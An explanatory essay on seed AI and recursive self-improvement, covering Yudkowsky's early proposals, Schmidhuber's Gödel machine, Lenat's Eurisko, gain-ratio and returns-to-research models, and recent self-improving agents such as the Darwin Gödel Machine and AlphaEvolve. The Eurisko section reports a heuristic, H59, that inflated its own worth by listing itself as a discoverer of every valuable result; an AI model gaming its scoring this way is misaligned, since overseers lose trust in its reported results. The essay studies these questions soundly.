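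General intelligence need not be human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky expected the first working system to be "a complete but imbecilic mind", with a crude version of every part it needed. These parts could be much worse than a person's, which makes the first system easier to build than a human-equivalent one. But programmers would still have to work out what the parts of a general mind are, which is much of the task ruled out by the original objection.

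He was also modest about what an early seed AI could contribute. A weak AI can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including itself, so it would have to begin with small components for which the programmers had supplied a simple measure of success. He divided the later progress into stages:

1. The AI is no more help than an ordinary tool for speeding up code.
2. It improves a handful of its components, but too little to speed up the project.
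3. It does a significant share of the work, while people supply nearly all the creativity.
4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the people do, but they are better at it.

Much of the early work does not require general judgment. If a component has a clear measure of success, a machine can try thousands of versions and keep the best, and so outperform a cleverer person who can try only a few. Yudkowsky's example was machine code, which people rarely write by hand any more because the work is dull and software does it well enough. But somebody has to choose the measures, and intelligence as a whole is much harder to measure than speed. So the first assumption holds for part of AI design but may not hold for the most important part.

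He allowed that an unintelligent process of self-improvement could in theory get around the problem, since evolution has no intelligence and eventually produced people. He preferred to aim for general intelligence first, partly because he could not see how to give such a process any grasp of human morality.

### Programs that change themselves

Many programs change themselves without being seed AIs. A compiler translates a program from the language people write in to the instructions a machine runs, and an optimizing compiler also rearranges those instructions to run faster. A compiler is a program too, so it can compile itself. Suppose programmers write a new optimizing compiler and translate it with an old one that does no optimizing. The result works, but slowly. When they run this slow compiler on its own source code, it produces a fast version. When they run the fast version on the same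 source code, they get another copy of the fast version, so the improvement stops.

The gains end after one round because the fast compiler finds the same improvements as the slow one, only sooner. It also doesn't understand what the program is for, so it fails the 1999 definition even though it rewrites its own code.

A program that learns can improve for much longer. A neural network learning to recognize giraffes changes its weights many thousands of times, but the rule for changing them stays as the programmer wrote it, so the network gets better at recognizing giraffes without getting better at redesigning itself. Yudkowsky saw human culture the same way, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge and culture has grown faster and faster, while the brains behind it have stayed nearly the same. He called this weak self-improvement, as opposed to strong self-improvement, in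 which whatever does the improving also gets better.

The line between learning and self-modification is a little blurred. A student who picks up good study habits learns faster with the same brain, and a program might learn something similar. But a program that can't alter its learning rule or architecture is still not a seed AI, however much it learns.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber produced a design that does satisfy the definition on paper. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer whose software has two parts. One part deals with whatever task the machine has, and it can be quite bad at it to begin with. The other part searches for proofs. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever is known about the surroundings, and a goal. A typical goal is to collect as much reward as possible over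 the rest of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

The proof searcher works through possible replacement programs and possible proofs about them. It is looking for a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program)

The machine changes its software only when it has found a proof that switching now is better than keeping its present program. Keeping the present program would mean continuing to search, so the proof has to account for other programs the machine might find later. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is the best one available, relative to the axioms and the goal. The machine therefore can't get stuck by making a small improvement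 that rules out a larger one.

The proof requirement also rules out many improvements. Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited time, his machine would have to ignore improvements it could not prove were improvements. A real machine would also have to ignore those whose proofs were too long to find. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either.

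People don't seem to improve AI this way. GPT-3's makers had no proof that a larger model would do better, only the results of smaller ones. A Gödel machine could act on evidence like this only if its axioms already covered how past results bear on future ones. It might easily prove that a new sorting routine gives the same answers as the old one in less time, but it would need axioms about jokes to prove that a new learning rule would make it better at understanding them.

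Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but the theory is useful for the question about judgment because the machine starts with none and searches through proofs instead. This suggests that self-improvement does not strictly require general intelligence at the start, but a machine without any would probably take far too long to find worthwhile improvements.

### Eurisko

In 1999 Yudkowsky called Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, which used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting mathematical ideas by altering short pieces of code. At first many of the results were useful, but as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the alterations rarely produced anything sensible. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains that AM needed new heuristics and had no way to discover them. In 1976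 he had the idea of letting the heuristics work on one another.

The results were terrible for years. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part. Many of these parts were more than a page long, and changing a page of code nearly always broke it. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of labeled slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Each slot had a narrow purpose, such as checking one kind of condition, so a change to it usually made some sense. Because Eurisko stored everything in this form, a rule that could alter a spaceship design could also alter another rule.

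In one case Lenat describes, Eurisko used a heuristic for generalizing anything that had often succeeded, and applied it to H12, another heuristic, which had often succeeded. It copied H12, changing "and" to "or" in one of the conditions. The copy passed the preliminary relevance check much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. After recording how they performed, it kept two, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in the "if" slots of heuristics.

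Other changes were less useful. Eurisko scored the worth of every item, and a new heuristic called H59 quickly rose almost to the maximum of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat had to put some of the code where the heuristics could not change it. Another new heuristic was to delete every heuristic that Eurisko had created, and it was itself one of the first deleted.

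Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules, and Eurisko simulated battles between fleets. After each battle it compared the two designs, generated design rules that would have favored the winner, and tested them on new fleets.

Most players brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns to the national tournament in 1981. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow ones with heavy armor and many small missiles. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, leaving 81 ships against 15. The enemy had no ships left after the fifth exchange. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, though nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won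 again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40. He went through the results every morning, throwing out bad heuristics and rewarding the ones he liked. He also admitted that most of the discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was enough for the ship to keep fighting as before.

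Lenat also used Eurisko to invent parts for three-dimensional computer chips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports three experiments that produced some novel designs and design rules. Eurisko combined regions of different materials, worked out what each combination would do, and checked whether it was useful. It quickly rediscovered standard devices such as the MOSFET, a common kind of transistor. Gibbons, the electronics expert, then advised working at a higher level of description, and heuristics about symmetry led to a tiny new device that computes two logical functions at once. According to Lenat, about one candidate in 500 was interesting, which is too few to search for by hand but enough for a machine to find.

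Eurisko passes part of the test for a seed AI. It improved some of the rules it used to find improvements, which a self-compiling compiler does not do. But it did not understand its own source code. Lenat stored the program's main control code in a form Eurisko could alter, hoping it would make useful changes, but the changes always caused bugs. Although code may have been Eurisko's native material, Lenat blamed the bugs on its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

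Lenat's own account suggests why Eurisko could not have kept going without him. The heuristics could improve one another only as long as the slots suited them, and on average Eurisko needed a new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics. Without new slots, pieces of code would grow too long to alter successfully, as they had in AM. Eurisko only rarely invented slots itself. It also needed fields that people had hardly explored, and it found no powerful new heuristics in set theory or number theory. Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he wrote his paper, but in 1984 he turned to Cyc, with its hand-written common sense, which suggests that he had come to see missing knowledge as the bigger obstacle.

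Other researchers could not easily check any of this. According to the online forum LessWrong, neither the code nor the technical specifications became public until Lenat's death in 2023. Yudkowsky thought the results "may have been mildly exaggerated" but still considered them unprecedented. He was surprised that hardly anyone had reused the methods, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc.

### The target of 2005 to 2010

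In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for finishing the project and said that 2005 would be better. He chose these dates as deadlines, not estimates of how long the work would take, because he feared that nanotechnology would soon be able to wipe out humanity and thought AI had to arrive first. After founding the Singularity Institute, he compressed the plan into three stages.

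Both dates passed without one. Good had also been too optimistic. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records AI predictions, quotes his view that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. A later version of LessWrong's entry on seed AI stated that none was known to exist and listed the Singularity Institute among the organizations trying to build one. An editor eventually marked the entry as out of date because the institute, which changed its name to MIRI in 2013, had moved on to research on making AI safe.

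The missed dates are poor evidence about whether an AI with some general intelligence can improve itself, because nobody had built such an AI. They are better evidence against the hope that a small team could soon design the general intelligence by hand, a task Yudkowsky himself estimated at 80 percent of the work.

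## When self-improvement continues and when it stalls

An AI that can improve itself once may not be able to do it again. An optimizing compiler gains nothing from a second pass over its own source code, and Eurisko needed Lenat's help to keep improving. In 1998 Yudkowsky tried to work out the conditions needed for improvement to continue, and people have argued ever since about whether those conditions hold.

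### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described a seed AI by three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing power it has, and efficiency is how much intelligence its software gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, and it also affects efficiency, because a more intelligent AI can better optimize its own code. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run. It rises as people build faster computers, but rises sharply only if the AI becomes intelligent enough to design better hardware.

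With power fixed, intelligence and efficiency form a loop. Suppose the AI's intelligence rises by a small amount Δi. It can then find an improvement in efficiency of

Δe = a × Δi

where a is the extra efficiency that each point of intelligence lets it find. The better software raises its intelligence again, by

b × Δe = ab × Δi

where b is the intelligence that each unit of efficiency buys. So the gain ratio, which is the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the round before, is a times b. Yudkowsky put this in words rather than symbols. An AI has "bottlenecked" when a is close to zero, because becoming more intelligent then helps it find hardly any new efficiency. It has reached what he called the Transcend Point when each gain leads to another at least as large, or at any rate large enough to keep the process going.

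Both a and b can change as the AI improves. Yudkowsky expected an early seed AI to speed up its existing parts until there was little left to speed up, and then to get stuck because it did not understand its own architecture. He thought Eurisko had stopped at about this point. Once an AI did understand its architecture, it could design new abilities for itself, and he expected its intelligence to "snap" upwards from somewhere below human level and rapidly pass it. He admitted that he was only guessing that this lack of understanding was the last bottleneck.

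Yudkowsky also thought that computing power might matter as much as architecture. If the first crude design needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain, it would be hard to build. But if it rewrote itself to be as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1 percent of its hardware to match its old intelligence, and it could use the rest to become more intelligent. An AI whose programmers had written efficient code from the start would have much less room to improve. It might stay at human level for years until faster computers arrived, though he thought ten years was the longest this could take.

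### Might it stop near human level?

Max More, a philosopher and futurist, had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he found an argument for it. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could reflect a universal bottleneck at that level. If there is such a bottleneck, AIs would get stuck there too.

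His answer was that people have never been in a self-improvement loop, since becoming cleverer does not give someone better genes for wiring a brain. Human level is therefore where evolution happened to leave us, and it faced limits that would not apply to a computer, such as the food a larger brain needs. This seems right, but it only removes a reason to expect AIs to stop at human level in particular, and they might still stop above or below it.

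A better reason to expect trouble near human level is that AI systems now learn so much from people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by letting models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This approach would be harder in biology, where testing an idea can require a slow and expensive experiment.

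### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and a seed AI starts at 60 and gains 6 points in its first round of self-improvement. If the gain ratio is always q, the next rounds add 6q, 6q² and so on. When q is below 1, the total gain is

6 + 6q + 6q² + … = 6/(1 − q)

| Gain ratio | Total gain | What happens |
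|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | Stalls at 72 |
| 0.85 | 40 | Approaches 100 |
| 0.9 | 60 | Passes 100 in round 11, approaches 120 |
| 1 | No limit | Passes 100 in round 7, keeps gaining 6 points a round |
| 1.1 | No limit | Passes 100 in round 6, gains keep growing |

With a ratio of 0.9, each improvement is smaller than the one before, but the seed still passes human level without an intelligence explosion, whereas at 0.5 it never gets close. So people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion can still accept that a seed AI could reach human level.

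The starting point and the first gain also matter. If the first round added only 2 points, a ratio of 0.9 would give 20 points in all, and the seed would stall at 80. To pass human level it needs

q > 1 − (first gain)/(distance to human level)

which is 0.85 for a first gain of 6 points and 0.95 for a first gain of 2.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so the gain ratio depends partly on the choice of scale. For example, a program whose speed goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 has gains of 1, 2 and 4, a ratio of 2. If we count doublings instead, its gains are steady at one each time, and the ratio is 1. The choice of scale does not affect whether a system ends up above or below human level.

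### Adding the engineers

No project would leave a weak seed AI to improve itself alone. Suppose that from the second round on, engineers add 2 points a round, and the seed can build on their improvements as well as its own. The gain in each round is then

q × (gain in the previous round) + 2

With a ratio of 0.5, the gains are 6, 5, 4.5, 4.25 and so on, approaching 4. The seed that stalled at 72 on its own now passes 100 in the tenth round. The engineers would have needed twenty rounds without its help.

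If engineers add h points a round and the ratio q is below 1, the gain per round settles at h/(1 − q). A seed with a ratio of 0.5 therefore doubles the engineers' pace, and one with a ratio of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain the difference between this amplification and a chain reaction. Each neutron in the reactor caused fissions that released k new neutrons on average. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and while k was below 1, the neutron count rose and leveled off after each step. On December 2, 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

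So a ratio below 1 keeps a seed AI from reaching human level only if the seed has to work alone. If engineers can always find another 2 points, the seed can't stall, and the ratio determines how much time it saves them. But the engineers may run out of ideas too. If their contribution fell by a fifth each round, they would add a total of only 10 points. The total gain would be (6 + 10)/(1 − 0.5) = 32, and the project would stall at 92.

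Outside observers may find it hard to tell which kind of growth is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar number for AI development, a "reproduction number". When it is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next. According to the paper, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. This need not happen at any particular level of ability, so human level is not special here either.

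A seed AI might be able to improve itself even if it is less intelligent than a computer scientist. On one estimate that Yudkowsky cites, natural selection went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before it produced people. The AI might need far fewer trials, because it would search more cleverly and could use each improvement at once. But mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. If a weak AI is similarly limited, people will have to make the improvements until it can do real computer science. Yudkowsky guessed that self-improvement would take off somewhere in the wide range between a better optimizing compiler and a very fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

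### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers thought a machine could not improve itself without limit, and Hall reports that they called the idea that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Half a century of disappointing programs supported their view. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their programmers had chosen in advance, and more general programs learned only when somebody programmed them. Von Neumann had worried about a "complexity barrier", because machines usually make things that are simpler than themselves.

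Another argument was that any learning machine must get stuck. To learn from a limited number of examples, a system has to favor some conclusions over others. A stronger bias lets the system learn faster, but it also narrows the range of things the system can learn and makes it more likely to settle on a mediocre answer. A system that learns fast enough to be useful will therefore be limited. Its gain ratio might start high and then fall as the system uses up the improvements that suit its bias.

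Hall accepted that all the programs so far had stalled, but denied that this proved anything about every possible program. By the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled organisms. He was more impressed by science, where one scientist can get set in his ways and stop learning, but the community includes people with different biases and seems to have no limit to what it can learn in the long run. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

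Hall's argument therefore only partly supports seed AI. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs as good as research scientists, and so would come later and more slowly than others feared. But a seed AI doesn't need unlimited self-improvement to reach human level. In the example, it needs 40 points, and engineers can supply some of them.

Hall's community also has to be diverse. Running thousands of copies of one model is easy today, but copies with the same bias may all get stuck in the same place. Hall was wrong about another obstacle, that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. He expected this because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field.

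### Do better designers make better designers?

The philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote about the intelligence explosion in 2010, thought the key issue was what he called the proportionality thesis. In the 2012 version quoted by Yudkowsky, an increase in a designer's intelligence raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount. If a system with an intelligence of 60 can design one at 66, the system at 66 can design one at 72, and the gain ratio is 1. If "the same amount" means the same percentage, the system at 66 can design one at 72.6, and the ratio is 1.1.

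Chalmers limited the thesis to a certain class of systems, but even for those it is an assumption that could easily be false. Yudkowsky described how it might fail. In many search problems, each equal step forward takes several times as much work as the last. Suppose an AI's improvement is the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work give an improvement of 3. If it adds those 3 to the thousand and tries again, it gets 3.0013. Yudkowsky called this an "intelligence fizzle". In such a world, a million AIs as capable as von Neumann would accomplish little more than one, so nobody would bother to build them.

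He didn't think we live in that world, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection also could not use the brains of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations, whereas an AI could use each improvement immediately to help make the next one.

Yudkowsky called this picture of evolution "incredibly oversimplified". He also said that better brains may have strengthened the selection for intelligence, in which case the later steps could have been harder without taking longer. Still, the evidence suggests that there was no barrier just below human level, at least for evolution, and a seed AI has to cross that same range. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above human level.

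### One machine or many firms?

The economist Robin Hanson had a different objection. He agreed that tools can help improve one another, but he doubted that one small project could do it alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of nearly everyone else. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost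 most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial insight, but a useful tool also needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. If AI works the same way, a lone seed AI would have a low gain ratio, while the industry as a whole might have a much higher one.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was much weaker than the one that produced human brains. He also pointed out that improvements don't always spread. China could catch up economically by importing knowledge from other countries, but chimpanzees never received our ancestors' genetic improvements and fell further behind. Whether one AI project could pull away from the rest depends on how readily its improvements spread to the others. By 2013 the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded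 him to take Hanson's view more seriously, though he still expected one project to get ahead.

So far, improvements seem to spread fairly well. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If Hanson is right, AI systems below human level could still help to produce human-equivalent AI, but as part of an industry of many firms and people rather than as one program rewriting itself.

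### Estimates of returns to software research

Economists have tried to replace these arguments with measurements. They compare how fast a field's software improves with how fast its research effort grows. If the number of researchers doubles twice while the software's efficiency doubles three times, the returns to research effort, r, are 3/2, or 1.5.

Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, twice as many researchers can more than double efficiency again, which adds even more researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never reaches a limit, as it does when the gain ratio is below 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives an example in which ability grows with the square of time, which is slower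 than exponential growth but has no ceiling.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that software had probably been improving faster than research effort was growing, meaning r was above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives their argument that AI could therefore accelerate for a while without new hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a figure of about 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues found across fields including computer vision and computer chess.

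Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill (2025) got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data do not settle the direction or size of the effect.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would imply. In their model,

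growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns r are λ/β. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

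The value of λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers usually get in one another's way or duplicate work, and Ord notes that the standard model restricts λ to at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be just under 1, though an analysis that set λ to 1 would probably change β too. Part of the explanation may be that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues say some of the progress credited to research may be due to bigger computers, which would make r look higher than it is. They also mention possible errors in the other direction, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training.

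In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess there is about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. Davidson and Houlden explain that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same estimates from 2024, so their guess is not independent support for Eth and Davidson's conclusion.

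### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can do so very well in their baseline model, but hardly at all in a model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In the second model, adding researchers helps little if every computer is already in use. The answer depends almost entirely on which model is right, and Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on computing power and wages.

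Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same computers. This works if the experiments can stay the same size. But suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent of the computing power of a full training run. If the company uses more efficient software to train a better model on the same computers, the full run uses as much computing power as before, and so does each experiment, so the company can't run more of them.

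The main question in this dispute is therefore whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. Sometimes they can, because they have found regularities that let them forecast a large model's performance from that of much smaller ones. But some ideas that help a great deal at large scale make little difference at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example, and conclude that the evidence is mixed.

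Time is another constraint. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. A large training run can take three months or more. Companies could improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run, but nobody knows how much time these approaches can save. Ord calls the time one round of self-improvement takes the generation time. He shows that AI cannot reach infinite capability in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however fast the improvements grow. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still considered one a credible possibility.

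All the calculations with r start from AI systems that already do all AI research, so they skip the stage that a seed AI below human level has to get through. During that stage people still do part of the work, which can limit how fast the research goes overall. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast.

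Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also model this stage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Like Yudkowsky in 1998, they multiply the strengths of the links in the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which can slow progress if the easy ideas have already been found. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more people or computers if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and think the figure has been rising.

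## How far today's AI systems improve AI

Economic models of self-improvement need figures for how much AI systems contribute to AI research, and some real figures have been available since 2025. The systems they measure are uneven in the way premise 4 allows. They write excellent code and solve hard mathematics problems, but they forget instructions and misjudge how much time they have. So we can check whether systems with gaps like these can help build better ones.

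Most of these systems are agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them run commands, edit files and read the results until they finish a task or give up. An agent might improve its own software, or the process that trains language models, or the next model as a whole. Most of an agent's ability comes from its model, but the software is much easier to experiment on. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) points out that anyone can try a new prompt or harness cheaply. Pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, gives slower and more expensive feedback because it is hard to tell whether a change will work at full scale.

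### An agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change was an improvement before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof and tested each change instead. Their program starts with one simple coding agent, made of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some Python code. The code gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. One round of improvement goes like this:

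1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test, beginning with 10 tasks. If it can do the basics it gets 50 more, and on the main test the best candidates get another 140.
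5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

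Short tests can exaggerate such gains. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score had risen from 14 to 38 percent, but nearly a third of that improvement disappeared on the full set, probably because the highest of many scores on a short test is usually partly due to luck. The rest of the improvement was real, and some of it carried over to work the agents had never practiced. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score.

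A competent programmer might think of the same changes. The agents gave themselves a better editing tool, which could show particular lines of a file and replace a phrase without rewriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to see which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agents it modified improved but it did not, and progress soon tapered off. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, and it suggests that the better agents were also better at making further changes. In the other, the program kept only the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive avoids this problem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored lower than their parents.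 A Gödel machine would have needed a proof that these changes were worthwhile before making them.

The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept the same weights through all 80 rounds, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Partway through his work on Eurisko, Lenat had to prevent it from changing some of its own code, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept scoring and selection outside the agents' control from the start.

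Zhang and colleagues also tried other models afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 19.0 percent with the original code and its crude tools, no better than its predecessor, and 59.5 percent with the evolved code. So a low score may reflect poor tools as well as a weak model, and an agent can fix the tools by itself. But it can't keep improving this way forever. Zhang and colleagues say that the model limits what their system can do, and the best proprietary agents, which experts designed by hand, still scored higher. The team would like an agent to rewrite the code that trains its model, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computing power.

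Some related systems have fewer restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools while working on a task.

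By Yudkowsky's 1999 definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a seed AI only with respect to its Python code. It can read, understand and improve that code, but not the billions of weights that let it understand code.

### Cheaper and faster training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that also evolves programs, but works on whatever program its user supplies. The user describes the problem and provides a simple program that solves it badly. The user typically also writes the evaluator, the code that scores solutions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the better versions go into the prompts for later rounds.

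Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the software and hardware behind Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a way of dividing up large matrix multiplications that made one of Gemini's core routines 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide, and it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the chip designers were using the system regularly. In two days it had found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months.

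Gemini has helped to reduce Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which is a small case of a system improving the process that produces it. But a 1 percent saving does very little to help find the next one. Making a routine 23 percent faster cuts its running time by about 19 percent (1 − 1/1.23), so if this saved 1 percent of the training time, the routine must have taken up only about 5 percent of it. Even if the routine had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter. A large gain from this kind of work therefore needs many separate improvements.

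AlphaEvolve also needs people to say what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky expected an early seed AI to work on components for which its programmers had supplied a simple measure of success, and AlphaEvolve works this way. Supplying the measure can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

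AI systems have become much better at tasks with measurable results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company gives to each of its new models. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

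Anthropic's models improved rapidly at this test, which gave them the same goal and the same starting code each time. Real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast, though. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Yudkowsky made the same point about seed AI in 1998. Google's engineers had presumably left much less room in their own code, which may be why AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent.

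In another experiment, agents had to find their own method for training a strong model on answers from a weaker one that was often wrong. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 100 percent if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 percent, using a total of 800 working hours and about $18,000 of computing. The comparison was uneven, since two people working 40 hours each would have spent only a tenth of that time. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents thought of the experiments themselves, and people contributed only the problem and the scoring method.

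### Work on the next model

Building a new model takes thousands of tasks, from fixing crashed machines to deciding what to try next, and most have no evaluator. We have to rely mainly on AI companies' own measurements of how many of these tasks AI systems now do.

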